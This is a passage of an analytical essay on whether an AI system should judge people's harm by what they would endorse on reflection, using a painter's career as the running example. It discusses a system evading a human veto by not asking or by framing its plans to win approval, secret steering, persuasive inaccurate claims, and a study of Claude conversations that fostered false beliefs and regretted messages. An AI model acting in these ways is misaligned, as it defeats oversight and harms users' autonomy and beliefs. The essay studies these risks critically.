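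A human veto adds a check when the system has misunderstood someone or obtained their consent unfairly. The person could stop any action that affected them, and trained staff could stop a whole type of intervention. If the system detected loneliness in 18% of a million people, staff couldn't review all 180,000 cases, but they could still decide whether to let the system rearrange people's messages at all.

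The veto would fail if the system treated it as one more thing to weigh. Each refusal leaves some harm in place, so a system that only minimised harm would have a reason to avoid asking, or to describe its plans in a way that made approval more likely. For the veto to work, the system would have to stop when someone told it to, even if it calculated that stopping was a mistake.

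## Judging harm by what people would endorse on reflection

People sometimes refuse help that they would have wanted if they had understood their situation. One response is to judge harm and help by a person's *reflective endorsement*, the approval they would give after thinking clearly with relevant information. On this proposal, a state counts as harm only if the person would agree after such reflection that it is bad for them, and help counts as welcome only if they would then accept it.

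Adding this test as an extra condition on an existing concept of harm can only lower the total. In the earlier example of 100 people, a finer model raised perceived harm from 300 to 480 by finding 18 quietly lonely people, each with a shortfall of 10. If 6 of them would say on reflection that they like their solitude, and everyone else counted as harmed would agree that they are badly off, the total falls to 420.

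A designer could instead replace the baseline with the test, and count as harm whatever people would call harmful on reflection. The total could then rise well above 480, because many of the contented people might see the other lives open to them and decide that they had missed something important.

### Informed advisers

Philosophers first used informed reflection to explain what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows everything relevant about his body and situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, which on Railton's account shows that they are good for Lonnie.

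The question is what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, which may differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. If Lonnie-Plus knew every street in the city, he would not need a map, but he could still want Lonnie to carry one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree.

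Railton's adviser judges what is good for one person, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure combines everyone's wishes into instructions for a machine. Those instructions could include leaving people's private lives alone.

### What the procedure has to specify

A designer first has to decide whose reflection counts. When a choice mainly affects one person, the obvious answer is that person's. But a man whose partner leaves him could conclude, after any amount of reflection, that the break-up harmed him, and nobody would be entitled to stop her from leaving on that basis. For the principles that govern AI assistants in general, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, look to fair deliberation across society instead of any one user's reflection.

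The designer also has to choose what information the person reflecting is given. Lonnie needs only one fact, but someone comparing careers needs to know about money, health, the chances of success and, to some extent, what each life would feel like. Vivid details can mislead even when accurate. A patient who watches films of every way an operation can go wrong may refuse it even though he has good reason to have it.

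The length of the reflection matters too. An hour may be enough to correct a factual mistake, while several years may change what a person cares about. A designer could let the reflection continue until the answer stops changing, but that may never happen, or the final answer may depend on the order in which the person learned things.

Yudkowsky separates three problems with predicting what a person would want on reflection: the prediction may be uncertain, the person's wishes may contradict each other, or the answer may be too far from the person's present views to explain to them easily. He recommends that the machine be slower to accept a "yes" than a "no". Under this rule, a system that estimated a 60% chance that someone would welcome its help would probably do nothing.

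### The painter who may regret it

Suppose a 35-year-old painter works long hours for very little money and has just turned down a full-time teaching job. Her wellbeing is 55, and the baseline is 50. A system with a detailed model of her predicts a 70% chance that at 60 she will regret her choice and have a wellbeing of 40, and a 30% chance that she will be above the baseline. The system could say nothing, tell her about the prediction, or secretly fill her screen with teaching jobs.

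Here is how four versions of her might answer.

| Who answers | Is the career bad for her? | What may the system do? |
|---|---|---|
| The painter now | No, it is hard but worth it | Nothing |
| The painter at 60, if she has regrets | Yes, she should have taken the job | It should have warned her |
| The painter with full information | The painting is good for her, but having no savings is not | Help her to plan her finances |
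| The painter, asked only about interference | She gives no verdict | Tell her once, but never steer her secretly |

Without the endorsement test, the system would count an expected shortfall of 7 points at age 60 (70% of 10). With the test, it would count 0 if it consulted the painter as she is now and 7 if it consulted her older self who has regrets.

The older woman knows how the career turned out, but she compares it with a life she has only imagined. Gilovich's research on missed chances suggests she may have forgotten why the alternative once looked difficult. This older woman also exists only if the painter stays. If the painter takes the teaching job, she may be sorry at 60 that she gave up art. If the chance of that is 60%, leaving lowers her risk of regret by only 10 percentage points.

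The painter's present self knows best what her work is like, but she has never been 60 with no savings. Her satisfaction could also be an adaptive preference, meaning that it has adjusted to her limited options.

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) offer a way for the fully informed painter to separate the painting from the poverty. They judge whether something benefits people by whether it helps them pursue their own life plans, and they hold that everyone is entitled to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life. They reject the idea that every part of a life can be valued on one scale, so extra income wouldn't automatically make up for lost art.

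On this view, the painter's low pay is a problem if it means she can't afford to heat her flat or will eventually have to stop painting. Help with a pension would be real assistance because it would support her plan. London and Heidari want to distinguish that kind of help from unjustified paternalism, which here would be pressuring her to replace her plan with the teaching job.

The question about interference is easier to answer, because the painter doesn't have to judge her career. She can say in advance whether she would want to hear a prediction of regret, and whether she would let a system change what she sees. She may refuse any interference even if she agrees that her career is bad for her, or want a warning even if she thinks it is going well. Three of the four versions accept some open help and none asks for secret steering, though a different painter's older self might wish someone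 had forced her to stop.

### Whether one person can compare many lives

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that an adviser could know what all of a person's possible lives would be like. Some lives can be experienced as they are lived only by someone ignorant of the others. An Amish woman may never have learned what else society offers, so an adviser who has lived in several cities can't experience her life as she does. If the adviser lived each life in turn and forgot it before the next, the memories would have to return at the end, and it is unclear why someone with so many incompatible memories would judge the lives well.

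A modest reply seems good enough for the painter. She has two or three realistic options, and she can talk to people who have chosen each. Her conclusion may be wrong, but it will be better informed than her first thoughts.

The reply works less well for a system that claims to have compared thousands of possible lives. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012) discusses keeping the different viewpoints separate and letting them negotiate, like members of a parliament, so that no single mind has to hold every life. But somebody still has to decide how many seats each life gets, and that decision could determine the result. Sobel's objection is therefore strongest against the largest claims of foregone flourishing.

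### Why the painter should listen to her informed self

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that learning so much would change a person's character, so it is unclear why the resulting person's opinion should have authority over the original person. If the painter vividly experienced forty other lives, she might come to find painting as trivial as a childhood hobby. Sobel warns that an adviser used to a far better existence might see the person's actual life as we would see severe brain damage, and decide that the person would be better off dead.

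Railton's approach gives a partial answer, because the adviser has to consider what is good for the person given her actual character. An adviser who merely dreaded becoming her again would not be doing that. But this requirement doesn't ensure that the adviser still understands what she values.

Designers could also limit how far reflection may change the painter. She might accept any change that came from learning about pensions or the art market, but reject one that made her indifferent to art. She would then have to choose the limits herself, and she could use them to protect a mistake, for example by ruling out any reflection that made her care more about money.

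### When one model does both jobs

A system that predicts what people would endorse will often use the same model that found the harm. Suppose it classifies 100 people as quietly lonely, but 40 of them are contented people who like to be alone. Staff ask all 100 to pay attention to their mood for a week and then say whether they are lonely, and 90% of each group answer correctly. Of the 60 lonely people, 54 say they are lonely, and so do 4 of the contented ones, so the staff confirm 58 cases, 93% of them correctly.

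If the system predicts the answers itself, it starts from its belief that all 100 are lonely, so it may well predict that all 100 would agree. Only 60% of its confirmed cases would then be correct, the same as before. The test would add no information, but it would make the system's conclusions look as if people had approved them.

A separate model could make the predictions instead. This would help only to the extent that its errors were different, and two models that learned about loneliness from similar text would probably share some mistakes. Checking the predictions against a random sample of people who have actually reflected is a stronger safeguard. But it can't settle cases where people still don't notice the feeling after a week of attention, which are the cases where a prediction would be most useful.

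### How a conversation can produce endorsement

Even real reflection can go wrong if the system supplies the information, because conversations with AI can change people's minds very effectively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four former world champions. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap.

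The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

People were also poor at noticing false claims. Participants' sense that a speaker had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot, so someone can leave such a conversation feeling well informed without being so. If a system gave the painter dozens of claims about poor artists and she then agreed that her career was harming her, her agreement would be weak evidence that it was.

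When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A designer could therefore have a system ask again several months later before treating an answer as an endorsement. This would help less if the system talked to the person every day and kept renewing the effect.

Waiting also doesn't help someone who has already acted. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to professional canvassers. Roughly four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, but participants had already made their first donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects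 on what people do. The painter could change her mind within a year, after giving up her studio in the first week.

A system could also steer people covertly, for example by slipping in a remark against the painter's career whenever she mentioned her work. Even if such remarks had little effect, open persuasion would still be a problem for reflective endorsement, because a system that helped someone reflect would probably discuss the subject openly and at length.

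Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion about public policy. People may be harder to persuade about their own lives, which they know well, or easier if they trust the system to understand them.

Several precautions could make it harder for an AI to steer people. The finding stated in the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a little teaching about AI helps. Designers could also limit how much a system says at once, or have a separate adviser present the case against its view. The system that would intervene should not be the only one that prepares the person to decide.

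### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic describes acceptable forms of reliance on Claude as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude for it is fine. It is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

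The same document asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it. That is close to a duty to look for subtle distress, but Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should not be paternalistic or assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and that it should ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

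OpenAI sets a similar limit in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. But the updated Spec, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think it over. It must not treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made.

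Under this rule, a model could mention the risk of regret to the painter when it was relevant, but could not act on what it predicted she would think at 60. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In another example from the Spec, a user is comparing job offers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model may use priorities the user has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them. The painter could then reply that she used to care about predictable hours but no longer does.

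The Spec also covers conflicts between a person's earlier and later wishes. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate dessert, the model should check once and place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't question the request, because the earlier instruction was only about impulse orders.

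Mowshowitz objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. His objection has some merit, since a person who made the rule calmly may have reflected more than the same person does when hungry. But if the earlier self always prevailed, the painter's choice at 25 could prevent a change of career at 45. How firmly an earlier choice should bind someone may depend on how long it binds them and how hard it is to undo.

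Both companies therefore treat a prediction of what people would endorse on reflection mainly as a reason to ask or inform them. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. These are rules for how models should behave, but CNA reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its current models don't yet fully follow the updated version.

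### Approval now and regret later

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a conflict between approval and regret in real conversations. They used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that might leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were more common, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of these three outcomes.

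In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk were rated positively more often than average. A system trained on such ratings could learn to encourage dependence. Sharma and colleagues also consider a less worrying explanation, that people may have a robust desire to defer. People might endorse some of that deference on reflection, as they do relying on Claude for code.

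In the main set, 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, contained signs that people had acted against their own values. Some had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and then regretted it. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". Signs that people had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048%. Most of those people still believed what the AI had confirmed, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

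A test based on approval at the time could miss both the unwanted messages and the false beliefs. A test based on later regret would catch the messages but miss most of the false beliefs, because people don't regret beliefs they still hold. Informed reflection could in principle catch both, but someone would have to establish which beliefs were false. That is harder when the AI has called a user's partner "toxic" than when it has confirmed a user's belief in a government plot.

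The study can't show how often approval turns into regret, because the ratings and the regrets came from different sets of conversations. The researchers also could detect regret only if the person expressed it in the same conversation, so they expect the true number of cases to be higher.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that people have to discover their values for themselves. If they are right, a system that correctly predicted the painter's considered view and acted on it would give her the life she would have chosen but deprive her of the chance to work out that she wanted it.

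### Asking people or predicting their answers

A system can find out what people would endorse by asking them after they have had time to think, or by predicting what they would say. Each method can detect some harms that the other can't.

| Kind of harm | Asking | Predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Distress that someone conceals | Works if the person trusts whoever asks | Can detect it, but ignores the person's choice to keep it private |
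| A low mood that someone hasn't noticed | May work after the person pays attention | Can suggest it, but is hard to check until the person notices |
| Distress that someone has forgotten | Needs a record made at the time | Needs similar evidence |
| A better life that someone missed | Means telling the person, which may hurt them | Avoids telling them, but nobody can check the answer |
| Regret in 25 years | Can't reach the person's later self | Can estimate it, with a large margin of error |
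| Harm to people who can't answer, such as newborns | Doesn't work | Is the only option |

Predicting what people would endorse on reflection covers more cases than asking them, but the extra cases are mostly ones where nobody can easily check the prediction. This matters because even people who know each other well often predict wrongly. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which relatives and other representatives guessed what treatment a patient would want, and found that they were right 68% of the time. An AI system might do better, and studies like these could test it because the patients could give their own answers.

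When the painter says that the system may warn her, she also gives it permission. An accurate prediction that she would say so is evidence of her wishes, but it doesn't give the system permission, just as correctly guessing that a neighbour would lend you his car doesn't entitle you to take it. In an emergency, the system may have to act on the prediction alone.

Predicting what people would endorse and asking them work best together. A system could use predictions to choose which questions to ask, then let people's answers determine what it does. Newborns and unconscious patients can't answer, so a parent or doctor would have to decide whether to act on a prediction about them.
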